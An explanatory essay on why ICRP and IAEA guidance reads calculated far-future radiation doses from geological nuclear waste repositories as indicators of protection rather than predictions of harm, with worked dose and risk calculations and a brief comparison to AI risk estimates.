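# Calculated radiation doses from nuclear waste repositories as indicators rather than predictions, and whether AI risk estimates can be read the same way

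## Repositories, radiation dose, and two ways to read a calculated number

Geological disposal is the permanent placement of solid radioactive waste deep underground, in rock stable enough to keep it away from people for thousands of years or more. It is meant mainly for the most hazardous waste, such as spent reactor fuel and the concentrated residue from reprocessing it. Before a regulator licenses a repository, the operator has to show that it will protect people long after it closes, and part of the evidence is a calculated radiation dose. For example, the operator might calculate that a person living near the site 200,000 years from now would receive 0.01 millisieverts a year.

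The regulator then has to decide what such a figure means. It could be a forecast about a real person in the far future, or a measure of how well the repository contains its waste under stated conditions. The two readings need different evidence and support different decisions. Most regulators start from the guidance of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that sets nuclear safety standards.

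### The parts of a repository

A repository consists of barriers, one inside another. The innermost is the waste form, a solid such as ceramic pellets of spent fuel or glass that holds the residue from reprocessing. A metal container encloses the waste form, and clay or another backfill occupies the space between the container and the tunnel wall. The host rock surrounds the tunnel. ICRP's *Radiation Protection Recommendations as Applied to the Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste* (1998) lists salt, granite, clay, basalt and volcanic tuff among the candidate host rocks. The surface environment of soil, wells, rivers and farms lies above the rock, and people could take in radionuclides (unstable atoms that emit radiation as they decay) there.

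The barriers have overlapping functions. The backfill, for example, can change the chemistry of the groundwater and also hold back radionuclides that have escaped from the container. The IAEA's *Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste*, a 2011 safety guide, recommends this overlap so that the system does not depend too heavily on any single barrier.

### Why a release comes late and nobody can check the dose

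For the most concentrated waste, the IAEA calls for practically complete containment for several hundred to several thousand years. Much of the hazard disappears in that time. Caesium-137, a strong source of heat and radiation in young waste, has a half-life of about 30 years, so its quantity falls by a factor of roughly ten billion over 1,000 years. The waste also cools, which makes it easier to work out how water and rock will behave later.

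Containers eventually corrode and groundwater reaches the waste. The radionuclides must then dissolve, and many dissolve poorly. Those that do dissolve travel through rock that lets little water pass, with only a small difference in water pressure to drive the flow, and minerals along the way take some of them up. Decay continues throughout the journey. The radionuclides that can reach the surface tend to be long-lived and mobile. Iodine-129, with a half-life of about 16 million years, decays by less than 1 per cent in 200,000 years, so protection against it has to come from slow release and dilution rather than from delay.

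No one can verify a dose so far ahead. The IAEA requires that safety after closure come from the repository's barriers and not depend on monitoring, although later generations may monitor if they choose. *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste* (Weiss, Larsson and colleagues, 2013), the ICRP's main publication on the subject, divides a repository's life into three periods according to how much oversight it receives. Operators supervise it directly while they fill it. After they seal it, regulators or society at large may keep records and restrict the use of the land. Eventually people may forget that it exists, and a dose calculated for 200,000 years ahead has to allow for that. In 1998 the ICRP described the main protection issue as exposure that "may or may not occur in the far future".

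Even an observer at the right place and time could not confirm the health effect. Instruments might detect the radionuclides in a well, but a dose of 0.01 mSv a year is far too small to show up in anyone's medical history, and natural radiation varies by much more than that from place to place.

Because the regulator can't inspect the outcome, it judges a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a facility or system is safe enough for a stated use. Besides the calculated doses, the IAEA expects a safety case to include the reasoning behind the design, comparisons with natural systems that resemble the repository, and an open account of unresolved issues. Analysts calculate the doses in a safety assessment, using several scenarios, each a possible combination of events and processes that could lead to exposure or harm. In one scenario, the containers corrode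 slowly and groundwater carries radionuclides upward. In another, a glacier or an earthquake disturbs the site. In a third, somebody unknowingly drills into the repository.

### From energy in tissue to a yearly risk

Radiation does harm by depositing energy in the body. The energy per kilogram of tissue is the absorbed dose, but equal absorbed doses do not do equal harm. Alpha particles, which give up their energy over a very short path, do more damage than gamma rays, and some organs are more prone to radiation-induced cancer than others. Effective dose corrects for both differences. The ICRP, in its general recommendations of 2007, defines it as

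E = Σ_T w_T × (Σ_R w_R × D_T,R)

Here D_T,R is the average absorbed dose in tissue T from radiation of type R. The radiation weighting factor w_R is 1 for gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles. The tissue weighting factor w_T is the tissue's share of the total harm when the whole body receives a uniform dose, and these shares add up to 1. The thyroid's share is 0.04, so a gamma dose to the thyroid alone gives 4 per cent of the effective dose that the same dose to the whole body would give. Effective dose is measured in sieverts (Sv), but doses from repositories are small enough that assessors use millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert.

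The harm in that definition is health detriment, the ICRP's measure of the total expected harm to health from a dose. It combines the probability of fatal cancer with weighted probabilities of non-fatal cancer and severe heritable disease, and accounts for years of life lost. For low doses, the ICRP puts it at 5.7 per cent per sievert, averaged over the whole population. Cancer contributes 5.5 percentage points and heritable effects 0.2.

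Two upper bounds apply when an operator designs a repository. The dose constraint is a bound on the annual dose from one source, and for waste disposal Weiss and colleagues give it as 0.3 mSv a year. It applies to the representative person, a hypothetical individual who stands for the more highly exposed people. The risk constraint, 1 in 100,000 a year, is the matching bound on the yearly probability of harm, and it also counts how likely the exposure is. Multiplying the dose constraint by the coefficient shows how close the two bounds are:

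0.3 mSv = 0.0003 Sv

0.0003 Sv × 0.057 per Sv = 0.0000171, or about 1.7 in 100,000

A person who received 0.3 mSv in a year would therefore take on a probability of about 1.7 in 100,000 of some eventual harm, most likely a cancer that could appear decades later. This is the same order of magnitude as the risk constraint of 1 in 100,000, which a dose certain to occur would reach at about 0.18 mSv. If the exposure is uncertain, the assessor also multiplies by its probability. For example, a 1 in 10 chance of receiving 1 mSv in a given year carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.057, or 5.7 in a million. That is below the risk constraint, even though the dose would be more than three times the dose constraint.

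The ICRP warns that the decimals do not imply precision, and it considers a rounded 5 per cent per sievert adequate for safety standards, which would give 1.5 in 100,000. COMARE's *Statement on low dose* (2025), from a British advisory committee on radiation and health, reproduces a table by Harrison and colleagues that gives cancer risk only to the nearest order of magnitude. In that table, doses of 0.1 to 1 mSv correspond to a lifetime risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

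A more basic uncertainty is whether the coefficient holds at such low doses. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, many of whom received far more than 0.3 mSv, and all at once. The ICRP halves the cancer risk per sievert to allow for low doses and slow delivery, then assumes that below about 100 mSv, risk rises in a straight line with dose, with no safe threshold. In its 2022 safety glossary, the IAEA calls this hypothesis unproven and "probably not provable" at low doses, but the most defensible basis for safety standards. The French Academies argued in 2005 for a practical threshold, and if they are right, the risk from 0.01 mSv could be zero.

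The conversion from dose to risk is partly a convention even for people alive today. The ICRP applies its coefficients to populations, not individuals, because sensitivity differs with age and sex. It also advises against multiplying very small doses by large numbers of people over very long periods to estimate the number of cancers. The same advice would rule out converting a far-future dose from a repository into a number of deaths.

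### Natural background as a yardstick

A calculated dose can be compared with the radiation everyone receives from natural sources. In its 2024 report to the General Assembly, UNSCEAR, the United Nations scientific committee on radiation, put the worldwide average dose from these sources at about 3.0 mSv a year. About 1.8 mSv of this comes from radon and thoron, radioactive gases that seep out of rock and soil, and from their decay products. Food and drink add about 0.5 mSv, radionuclides in the ground 0.4 mSv and cosmic rays 0.3 mSv. Many older texts give an average of 2.4 mSv. The committee attributes the change to better methods and wider data, and does not conclude that people's exposure has risen.

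| Annual dose | Share of average natural background | Calculated risk per year of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mSv (the example above) | about 1/300 | about 1 in 1.75 million |
| 0.3 mSv (dose constraint) | 1/10 | about 1 in 58,000 |
| 3.0 mSv (average background) | 1 | about 1 in 5,800 |

The dose in the example thus equals a little over one day of average natural radiation. Local averages run from about 1 to 14 mSv a year. *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), a notice from Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, gives about 1.7 mSv for Australia, and COMARE cites about 2.3 mSv for the United Kingdom. These two averages differ by twice the dose constraint of 0.3 mSv. That does not make an extra 0.3 mSv acceptable, because the builders of a repository choose to expose later generations to whatever escapes from it, whereas nobody chooses the natural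 dose for other people.

### Prediction and indicator

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and it can turn out to be wrong. An indicator is a quantity that someone calculates under stated assumptions to compare options or judge protection, without claiming that the calculated outcome will happen.

Car crash tests are a familiar example of the second. A laboratory drives each model head-on into the same kind of barrier at the same speed, with the same kind of dummy in the driver's seat, and measures the forces on the dummy. Buyers can use the scores to compare how well cars protect the driver in that kind of collision. The scores don't predict whether a particular owner will crash, or how, so a frontal score isn't wrong because the owner of a top-rated car skids sideways into a tree and dies.

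An indicator can still be misleading. If a manufacturer strengthened only the part of a car that hits the test barrier, the car's ranking would mislead buyers about most real collisions. Investigators can discover this by comparing test scores with injuries on the road. Repository assessors can't compare calculated doses with actual doses in the far future, so their confidence in a calculated dose has to come from the assumptions and science behind it.

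Read as a prediction, the 0.01 mSv figure assumes that somebody will live at the site 200,000 years from now, draw contaminated water, eat roughly the assumed diet and have a body that responds to radiation as ours do. Nobody can justify all of those assumptions. If the figure is read as an indicator, they only need to be reasonable and stay fixed between calculations. If a second design gives 0.1 mSv under the same assumptions, the tenfold difference comes from the repository and not from guesses about future farming. Weiss and colleagues read calculated doses as indicators for times beyond several hundred years.

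Comparing a calculated dose with a limit is harder to justify than comparing the doses of different designs. Suppose the assessors' assumptions about wells and diet make every dose five times too low. The designs still rank in the same order, but a design with a calculated dose of 0.1 mSv should have come out at 0.5 mSv, above the dose constraint. A regulator who uses the figure to decide whether a repository passes therefore has to trust its absolute size to some degree, even without expecting anyone to receive that dose.

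The same question arises for AI risk estimates. An AI risk estimate gives the probability or expected amount of harm from an AI system over a stated period, such as the number of deaths expected in a year from attacks the system helped someone carry out. Analysts may have few or no past cases of such harm, and a developer or regulator may have to act on the estimate before any outcome could confirm or refute it. They need to know whether an estimate they cannot defend as a prediction is still useful as an indicator.

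## What the ICRP and the IAEA say a far-future dose means

The ICRP and the IAEA gradually came to treat far-future doses as indicators, in publications from the mid-1980s to 2026. Both hold that a dose calculated for the distant future does not forecast harm. They differ on how far into the future this begins to apply, and they give more than one reason for it. The reasons matter to a regulator because they do not all weaken the estimate in the same way.

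### How the wording developed

The history begins with the ICRP's *Principles for the Disposal of Solid Radioactive Waste* (1985), which widened the ICRP's system from limiting dose to limiting risk. The ICRP made this change because ordinary dose limits suit exposures that people will almost certainly receive, such as those from a power station's routine discharges. A repository might expose someone only after an earthquake or many thousands of years of slow leakage. The ICRP also discussed how far into the future to add up doses.

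In 1991 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), the IAEA and the Commission of the European Communities issued a "collective opinion" on whether long-term safety could be evaluated. They described the calculated consequences of disposal as "indicators of safety that can be compared with criteria". That wording allows for a pass mark but doesn't specify what the number indicates if it doesn't indicate harm. In the IAEA's *Safety indicators in different time frames* (1994), a group of experts adopted a stricter version, concluding that dose and risk "can only be considered as indicators of safety".

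Collective dose, the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, is a main subject of the ICRP's *Radiological Protection Policy for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1997). The ICRP advised against leaving individual doses out of the sum merely because they are small. But it wanted assessors to split long-term totals into blocks by size of dose and by time, and to examine the uncertainty of long forecasts critically. It was wary of forecasts of health detriment beyond several hundred years and of forecasts of collective dose beyond several thousand years. It makes sense to be wary of detriment forecasts sooner, because they need everything a collective dose forecast needs, plus a risk coefficient that still holds.

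A year later, ICRP's *Radiation Protection Recommendations* (1998) attributed the growing uncertainty to incomplete knowledge of the disposal system, the geology and surface environment, and "human habits and characteristics". The ICRP also adopted the position there that it still holds, that a dose calculated beyond several hundred years indicates the protection the repository gives and does not measure health detriment. It repeated this position in its general recommendations of 2007, which also kept the dose constraint for waste disposal at 0.3 mSv a year.

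The IAEA's 2011 safety requirements for disposal apply criteria of 0.3 mSv a year and a risk of about 1 in 100,000 to the calculated result. The IAEA also cautions that uncertainty may eventually become too large for these criteria to be a reasonable basis for a decision. *The safety case and safety assessment for the disposal of radioactive waste* (2012) is the IAEA's guide to the supporting argument.

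In the fullest statement, published in 2013, Weiss and colleagues wrote that estimates of dose or risk beyond about several hundred years "should not be regarded as direct measures of health effects" and called them "indicators of the protection afforded by the geological disposal facility". Elsewhere, the same summary cites the 2007 recommendations as saying that effective dose loses its direct connection to health detriment after "a few generations", which is closer to one century than to several. Both periods are best read as rough estimates of when it becomes impossible to predict how people will live or what doctors will be able to treat.

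The ICRP changed one sentence before it published this guidance. In the draft released for consultation in July 2011, Weiss and colleagues called the scientific basis for "dose and risk assessments" at very long times "questionable". In the published summary, they confined the doubt to "assessments of detriment to health" and replaced "questionable" with "uncertain". A reader of the draft could have asked why designs should be compared by a dose with a questionable scientific basis. Under the published wording, a dose calculation may be sound even when its conversion into harm is not. But the new wording doesn't establish that the calculation is sound, because in the preceding sentence they still concede that the rock, the engineered barriers and above all the surface will evolve "in a less predictable way".

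This guidance was still in place in March 2026, when *Overview of Publication 159* (Takala, 2026) presented new recommendations for surface and near-surface disposal as a companion to it. In the new publication, the ICRP (2026) adds that, for the distant future and for unlikely scenarios, the search for the best-protected design needs support from "robustness, defence in depth, etc.". Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that people stay protected if one fails. The ICRP is also revising its 2007 general recommendations and expects this to take several years.

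The agreement among these texts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because a connected group of specialists has restated one position for three decades. The IAEA's experts took their formula from an opinion that the IAEA had helped to write. Weiss and colleagues took the principle of equal protection from the 1998 recommendations and the two constraints from those of 2007. In the draft, they thanked the NEA and the IAEA, among others, for supporting their meetings. Guidance ought to be consistent, so the repetition is not a fault, but the position has to be judged by its reasons rather than by how many texts repeat it.

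### Fading knowledge and a changing link to harm

Assessors calculate doses and their effects in steps, which the IAEA puts in order. They start with the flow of radionuclides through the barriers, then calculate the flow from the rock to the surface, the concentration in soil or water, the dose to a person, the risk, and the effect on health. Each step needs the results of the one before it and adds its own assumptions, so the effect on health is the most uncertain.

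One reason for calling the dose an indicator is that calculating it requires knowledge of the waste system, the rock and the surface, which becomes less certain further into the future. The uncertainty grows faster for some of these than for others. The IAEA considers large natural changes deep underground unlikely for 10,000 years at a geologically stable site, and it doesn't expect major ones for a million years. Farming, diet and the position of rivers can change much sooner.

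The other reason is that even a perfectly accurate dose would not determine the harm, because the relation between dose and harm depends on the science and medicine of the time. In the 2011 draft, Weiss and colleagues pointed out that radiation scientists had already revised the risk coefficients, and that doctors may become able to cure or lessen the effects of radiation. They considered it impossible to predict the direction of these changes.

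The IAEA's figures show that the estimated harm from a given dose rose about fivefold between 1977 and 1990. With the coefficient that the ICRP adopted in 1977, a dose of 1 mSv carried a risk of about 1 in 100,000. The ICRP's 1990 recommendations put the risk of fatal cancer at 5 per cent per sievert, or 5 in 100,000 for the same dose. The 2007 revision was much smaller, so the radiobiology may be settling down, but future changes in medicine are harder to guess.

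Changing the overall coefficient scales the risk of every design equally and leaves their order unchanged, but changing the weighting factors inside effective dose can reorder them. If design A gives 0.02 mSv a year, all from gamma rays, and design B gives 0.03 mSv a year, all from alpha particles, A looks better. If radiobiologists later halved the weighting factor for alpha particles from 20 to 10, B's dose would fall to 0.015 mSv a year and B would look better. A ranking is therefore most reliable when the designs release a similar mix of radionuclides or when their doses are far apart.

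Errors about the barriers can change the order of the designs more directly, since designs often differ in their barriers. The IAEA admits that uncertainty about how radionuclides move through the barriers and the rock "afflicts almost all safety indicators". An assessor who treats the dose as an indicator doesn't need to know what people will eat in 200,000 years, but still needs a sound model of how the container corrodes.

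### A calculated risk that nobody will run

A total risk has a further peculiarity. In an annex to its 1994 report, the IAEA combines scenarios with the formula

R = γ × Σ_i P_i × E_i

Here P_i is the probability of scenario i, E_i is the dose a given individual would receive in it, and γ is the risk per unit of dose. The scenarios must exclude one another, and their probabilities must add up to 1. Assessors should add risks only where the same person could face them. A dairy farmer might live at the site whether or not the rock has cracked, so assessors should add the farmer's risks from those two scenarios, but not the risk to a technician who handles a drill core, because the technician is a different person.

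Take a repository with two possible futures. In the first, which has a probability of 0.9, it leaks slowly and gives the farmer 0.01 mSv a year. In the other, with a probability of 0.1, a fault opens a faster path for groundwater and the farmer receives 1 mSv. The probability-weighted dose is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 mSv

At 5.7 per cent per sievert, this gives a yearly risk of about 6.2 in a million, below the risk constraint of 10 in a million. But no farmer will face that risk, because the actual risk will be about 0.6 in a million if the rock stays intact, or 57 in a million, more than five times the constraint, if the fault opens.

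The IAEA observes that a future person lives in only one of the scenarios, and that this person's risk may be higher or lower than the total. The total describes the situation as people see it today, before anyone knows which future will occur. This would be true even if every probability were exactly right. Assigning those probabilities is hard, and the IAEA concedes that the process "may appear a rather arbitrary" one. Weiss and colleagues accept the combined figure, but they note in the draft that looking at the probability and the dose separately may help.

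### What the IAEA asks of a calculation in three periods

The IAEA asks for different things for different periods after a repository closes, because knowledge of conditions gradually decreases the further ahead one looks. It divides the time after closure at 10,000 and a million years, and stresses that neither boundary is sharp.

| Time after closure | What assessors can assume | What the IAEA asks for | How it describes the result |
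|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10,000 years | Stable deep rock; a surface broadly like today's | Doses and risks for a range of surface conditions, with other indicators in support | "general indications" of performance and safety |
| About 10,000 to 1 million years | Mostly stable deep rock; a surface altered by ice ages | Simplified doses to present-day communities, and more comparison with natural radioactivity | "illustrative" calculations and "indicative" doses |
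| Beyond about 1 million years | Less and less, even about the rock | Little, since even qualitative work would barely help a decision | "little credibility" |

For the first 10,000 years, the IAEA argues for assuming a familiar surface, partly because people have shaped the land since farming began about 10,000 years ago and will probably want to keep it fit for farming. Climate change may dry up rivers or raise the sea moderately, so the calculations should cover a range of conditions. Even for this period, the IAEA doesn't regard the results as "accurate predictions of future repository performance". It therefore treats doses as indicators from the start, and its boundary at 10,000 years marks a change in method. The ICRP's boundary of several hundred years marks the point at which dose stops being a measure of harm.

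Between 10,000 and a million years from now, ice sheets may advance and retreat several times, and the sea could fall by as much as 140 metres. The IAEA considers the range of possible landscapes and ways of life too wide to model reliably. It therefore tells assessors to assume instead that communities will be like today's and live under today's conditions. Assessors can do this with a reference biosphere, a standard description of the surface and of people's habits. The IAEA calls doses calculated for this period "indicative", which would include the 0.01 mSv at 200,000 years in the earlier example.

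Beyond a million years, most of the waste's remaining hazard comes from uranium, thorium and their decay products, which also occur in nature, so the waste differs less from natural sources of radiation. At about 10 million years, even geological predictions have little scientific basis because of mountain building, continental drift and massive erosion.

The IAEA rejects ending an assessment while doses are still rising, although a cut-off date could spare a regulator much of this difficulty. Radionuclides from a deep repository may need much longer than 10,000 years to reach the surface, so a cut-off at 10,000 years could make a poor repository look perfect. It would also contradict the principle that protection should not depend on when a person lives. The IAEA generally wants assessors to continue until they have covered the peak dose. This advice would be hard to follow if the peak came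 after a million years, because the IAEA gives such late assessments little credibility.

For the later periods, it adds measures from lower on the ladder. Assessors can calculate the concentration in groundwater without assuming what people eat, and can compare it with natural levels. They can also compare the flow of radionuclides from the rock to the surface with the natural flow carried by erosion and rivers. These comparisons can also mislead. Rock salt contains very little natural radioactivity, so a small release from a repository in salt may look like a large local increase. Many radionuclides in the waste don't occur in nature, so there is no natural level to compare them with.

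Assessors have also compared the toxicity of the waste with that of natural uranium ore. In most published comparisons, the waste's toxicity falls to that of the ore after between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand years. The range is wide because the comparisons use different assumptions about what to compare. The toxicity of waste in its container also doesn't show how much will escape. The IAEA still regards dose and risk as "the most fundamental of the indicators of safety", despite the difficulties of using them for the far future.

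### Direct, indirect and no oversight

The ICRP's three periods of oversight depend on what people do, and no fixed dates separate them. In the 2011 draft, Weiss and colleagues expected direct oversight to last at least tens to hundreds of years from the start of operations. Direct oversight may include observation after the last waste package goes in. Throughout this period, the operator can repair faults and revise the safety case.

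Indirect oversight begins as the operator seals the tunnels, and for a time parts of a repository may be under indirect oversight while others are still under direct oversight. While indirect oversight continues, somebody would know where an unexpected release came from, and Weiss and colleagues rule out accidental drilling into the waste.

The period of no oversight, when people have forgotten the repository, may begin gradually or follow a war or the destruction of records. The ICRP wants people to preserve the memory of the repository for as long as they can, but designers have to assume that the memory may be lost.

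A container corrodes at the same rate whether or not anyone remembers the repository, so forgetting it does not by itself change the dose calculated for a slow release. For this reason Weiss and colleagues treat a forgotten repository as a "functioning facility" and classify exposures from its expected evolution as planned, meaning that they come from a source that somebody introduced deliberately. The dose constraint of 0.3 mSv a year therefore still applies, and the people who chose the design remain responsible for the dose however late it occurs.

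The ability to respond does change. If an event outside the design basis (the range of developments that the designers planned for) breaks the repository open while oversight continues, the authorities can deal with it under the rules for emergencies or for existing contamination. Once oversight ends, the source may go unrecognised. Designers can estimate the effects of such events in advance with simplified calculations. Weiss and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a few millisieverts (mSv) a year or with 20 to 100 mSv in the first year, depending on the scenario, and reading them as a sign of how robust the repository is.

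### The uses that remain

In the draft, Weiss and colleagues say that these evaluations "are not considered to be predictions". The purposes they give are comparing designs, judging how well the system can isolate and contain the waste, and testing robustness. The IAEA adds practical uses, such as choosing a site, guiding engineering work and explaining the repository to people without technical training. Neither lists protecting particular people as a purpose. Weiss and colleagues expressly exclude using the figures to protect "specific individuals or populations", so a calculated dose of 0.01 mSv is not an assurance to any future village.

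The judgement about isolation and containment is hard to interpret. In the published summary, Weiss and colleagues require the safety case to show that any far-future releases will be within the radiological criteria. The same paragraph later warns that "the strict application of numerical criteria may be inappropriate" in the distant future, and that in the very long term dose and risk criteria should be used to compare options. An operator with a calculated peak of 0.4 mSv at 300,000 years could cite this warning in reply to an opponent who cited the requirement.

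The two passages are consistent only if the regulator treats the constraint as a benchmark and weighs a dose above it along with the other evidence. The ICRP's account of optimisation supports this reading. Optimisation is the repeated search for the design that keeps exposures as low as is reasonable, given economic and social factors. In 1998 the ICRP described optimisation for waste disposal as "a judgmental, essentially qualitative process".

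### Equal protection without a measure of harm

The ICRP holds that people in the future deserve "at least the same level of protection as the current generation", but also that the calculated dose does not measure their harm. These claims seem to conflict, because protection from radiation means protection from the harm it does. If nobody can say how much harm 0.3 mSv will do in 50,000 years, it is unclear how a calculated dose below 0.3 mSv shows that people then will be as well protected as we are.

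Weiss and colleagues argued in the 2011 draft that designers need to estimate how well each option protects people and judge whether that protection is acceptable "in the light of the level of protection accepted today". Designers do not need to know how healthy a future population will be. Because nobody can tell whether the harm from a given dose will rise or fall, they have to rely entirely on current understanding to protect future people. Equal protection then means applying the same standard to a person in 50,000 years as to someone living near the site today. The published summary is consistent with this, since the 0.3 mSv constraint applies "without any weighting of doses in the distant future".

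This removes the contradiction but weakens the promise. Suppose people in 50,000 years are three times as sensitive to radiation as we are. A dose of 0.3 mSv would then carry a yearly risk of about 5 in 100,000 instead of 1.7 in 100,000, and they would be less well protected than we are even though the repository had met the same standard. If medicine had made cancer easy to cure, they would be better protected. The ICRP can promise equal treatment under present knowledge but not equal safety, so the words "at least" overstate what its method can guarantee.

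The constraints do not apply to somebody who unknowingly drills into the waste. In the draft, Weiss and colleagues accept the possible high dose as "an inescapable consequence" of concentrating the waste in one place.

The weaker promise matters more the closer the calculated dose is to the constraint of 0.3 mSv a year. At a calculated dose of 0.01 mSv a year, a threefold rise in people's sensitivity to radiation would leave the risk at a tenth of what 0.3 mSv carries today. At 0.25 mSv, the same rise would make the risk two and a half times what 0.3 mSv carries today. A calculated dose far below the constraint therefore supports a claim of equal protection much better than one just below it, even though both meet the same criterion.

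## Choosing the assumptions and calculating the dose

To calculate a far-future dose, assessors model how radionuclides move from the waste into the food and water of people at the surface. Some of the numbers they need are measurements, and others are extrapolations from measurements to periods far longer than anyone has observed. The rest are conventions, which assessors adopt because no observation could determine the right value. Conventions matter most in the last step, where assessors have to assume who will live at the site and how.

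### From the waste to the surface

The calculation begins with the inventory, which is the activity of each radionuclide in the waste. Activity is the number of decays per second, measured in becquerels (Bq). Operators work out the inventory from measurements, waste records and calculations of what formed in the reactor. The inventory at any later date follows from the laws of radioactive decay, and this is one of the most reliable kinds of extrapolation.

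Many of the radionuclides in the waste will never matter at the surface. *The BIOMASS Methodology* (IAEA, 2025), a guide to modelling the surface environment, lets assessors leave out those that are scarce or that would decay before they could reach anyone. Assessors usually justify this with a simple, deliberately pessimistic calculation. They still have to account for radionuclides that form later. Polonium-210 has a half-life of 138 days, so any in the waste at closure will be gone within a decade or so. But radium-226 decays into more of it, so assessors have to include polonium wherever the radium goes.

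The next step is to estimate when the containers will fail. Laboratories can measure how fast a metal corrodes over years or decades. If a ten-year experiment gave a steady rate of one micrometre a year, a wall 5 centimetres thick would last 50,000 years at that rate, and the experiment would have covered 0.02 per cent of that time. The assessor therefore also needs chemical reasons to think that the rate won't rise, for example when the groundwater changes. For spent fuel in the most durable containers, the IAEA says that the delay before any release may be hundreds of thousands of years. Other kinds of waste may start to release radionuclides soon after closure.

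Once water reaches the waste, the release rate of each radionuclide depends on how firmly the solid waste holds it, how soluble it is and how much of it sticks to nearby materials. Experimenters can measure solubility for a given water chemistry, but the assessor has to judge what the chemistry around the waste will be. Some radionuclides, such as carbon-14 in methane, can also escape as gas.

In the clay and rock, a radionuclide that sticks to mineral surfaces moves more slowly than the water that carries it. A common way to calculate the delay is the retardation factor

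R = 1 + (ρ / n) × K_d

Here ρ is the dry density of the rock and n is its porosity, the fraction of its volume that water fills. The distribution coefficient K_d is the amount of the radionuclide on each kilogram of rock divided by its concentration in the water. With a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a porosity of 0.1 and a K_d of 0.01 cubic metres per kilogram, R is 201. If water took 1,000 years to cross the rock, the radionuclide would take about 200,000 years, and much of it might decay on the way. Iodine barely sticks to most minerals, so its R is close to 1 and it travels almost as fast as the water.

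Geologists measure K_d on rock samples and groundwater flow in boreholes, and assessors extrapolate from these measurements to the rock between the boreholes and to conditions after future ice ages. The *Geological Disposal Generic Environmental Safety Case Main Report*, from Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, bases its analysis on "well-established scientific knowledge" of such processes and of radioactive decay. That description is fair for the physics and chemistry but less so for the values, because assessors can know how minerals take up a radionuclide without knowing how many fractures cross a block of undrilled rock.

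### Turning a release into a dose

The assessor has to pass the results for the rock to a model of the surface. The boundary between the two models could be a well, a river bed or the bottom of the soil. The IAEA regards it as a modelling convenience rather than a feature of the site, so different assessors may draw it in different places.

A simplified example shows how much depends on this step. Suppose that 1,000,000 Bq of iodine-129, or about 0.15 grams, leaves the rock each year and enters a well that supplies 10,000 cubic metres of water a year. An adult drinks 600 litres of this water a year, or about 1.6 litres a day.

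1,000,000 Bq ÷ 10,000 m³ = 100 Bq per m³ = 0.1 Bq per litre

0.1 Bq per litre × 600 litres = 60 Bq

60 Bq × 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ Sv per Bq = 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ Sv = 0.0066 mSv

The factor of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ Sv per Bq is a standard coefficient for an adult who swallows iodine-129. It combines the behaviour of iodine in the body with the radiation and tissue weighting factors. It also includes the dose the iodine will deliver in later years while it remains in the body, so an "annual dose" calculated with it is the dose from one year's intake.

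If the well supplies only 1,000 cubic metres a year, and the waste, container and rock stay the same, the concentration rises tenfold and the dose becomes 0.066 mSv. At 220 cubic metres a year, the dose would reach the ICRP's dose constraint of 0.3 mSv.

Although the size of the well is a convention, the assessor can't pick just any volume, because the share of the release that reaches the well depends on the hydrology. A well that pumps less water may also draw in less of the contaminated groundwater. If the smaller well caught only a tenth of the release, the concentration would return to 0.1 Bq per litre and the dose to 0.0066 mSv. The IAEA therefore wants assessors to justify the volume by which they divide a release and to keep it consistent with the flows in their model of the rock.

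The example also leaves out food. If a farmer irrigated crops or watered cattle from the well, iodine would reach people through vegetables, meat and milk. Each route needs its own figures for uptake by plants and animals, and these vary a good deal between soils.

### The representative person and present-day habits

Nobody knows who will live near a repository in 50,000 years, so assessors have to invent the representative person. In the 2011 draft of their guidance, Weiss and colleagues ask assessors to place this person where and when the concentration of radionuclides at the surface is highest, though they admit that people may no longer live there by then. The person's habits should be "reasonably conservative and plausible", and exposure should last a whole lifetime. Because children's bodies and diets differ from adults', they recommend calculating separate doses for infants up to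 5 years old, children from 6 to 15 and adults.

Assessors usually compare several groups of people with different ways of life by calculating a dose for a representative member of each. A regulator then normally compares the highest of these doses with the constraint. The highest dose doesn't always bring the highest risk, because the scenario that produces it may be unlikely.

Nobody can predict how people will live in the future, so assessors normally assume habits and technology like those of the present or the past, at the site or somewhere similar. According to the IAEA, they also often assume the greatest reasonable use of local resources, since people who eat local food and drink local water take in the most radioactive material.

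The convention is pessimistic in one respect. Assessors assume that people use today's drills and pumps to bring up contaminated groundwater, but not today's instruments that could detect the contamination. This is defensible because few owners of private wells test them for radionuclides now, and Weiss and colleagues say that nobody can count on people in the far future being able to protect themselves.

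Physical facts also limit the convention. People need a certain amount of food and water in any century, and a piece of land can grow only a limited amount of food. A family cannot live entirely on food from a contaminated patch the size of a tennis court, and the IAEA expects the assumed habits to be sustainable on the contaminated area. Hunter-gatherers range over far more land than farmers, so they would get a smaller share of their food from any one contaminated place.

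Regulators sometimes prescribe habits such as diet. The assessor then treats them as fixed, so they add nothing to the calculated uncertainty. This keeps different assessments consistent, but the resulting range can look narrower than it should, given how little we know about the future. A reader who sees a dose of "0.005 to 0.02 mSv" needs to know whether the calculation varied diet or held it fixed.

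In the 2011 draft, Weiss and colleagues wanted assessors to consider only natural changes in the surface environment, because anyone could only speculate about human influence. The IAEA now includes different paths for future greenhouse gas emissions among the uncertainties that assessors typically explore with scenarios. Climate scientists can estimate the effects of a given level of emissions, even though nobody can predict what that level will be.

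### Why there is no standard biosphere

The calculation must also assume a surface environment, or biosphere, for the representative person to live in. Agreeing on one reference biosphere for every repository would make doses comparable, much as a crash laboratory uses the same barrier for every car.

An international study called BIOMOVS II, which ran from 1991 to 1996, had a working group on reference biospheres. Lindborg, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Safety assessments undertaken using the BIOMASS methodology* that the group considered whether countries could develop internationally accepted standard models. It concluded that such models would be hard to apply, because a biosphere model has to reflect the context of each assessment. In the iodine example, a standard well may suit inland farmland, but it would be of little use for a site where the groundwater comes up under the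 sea or into a bog.

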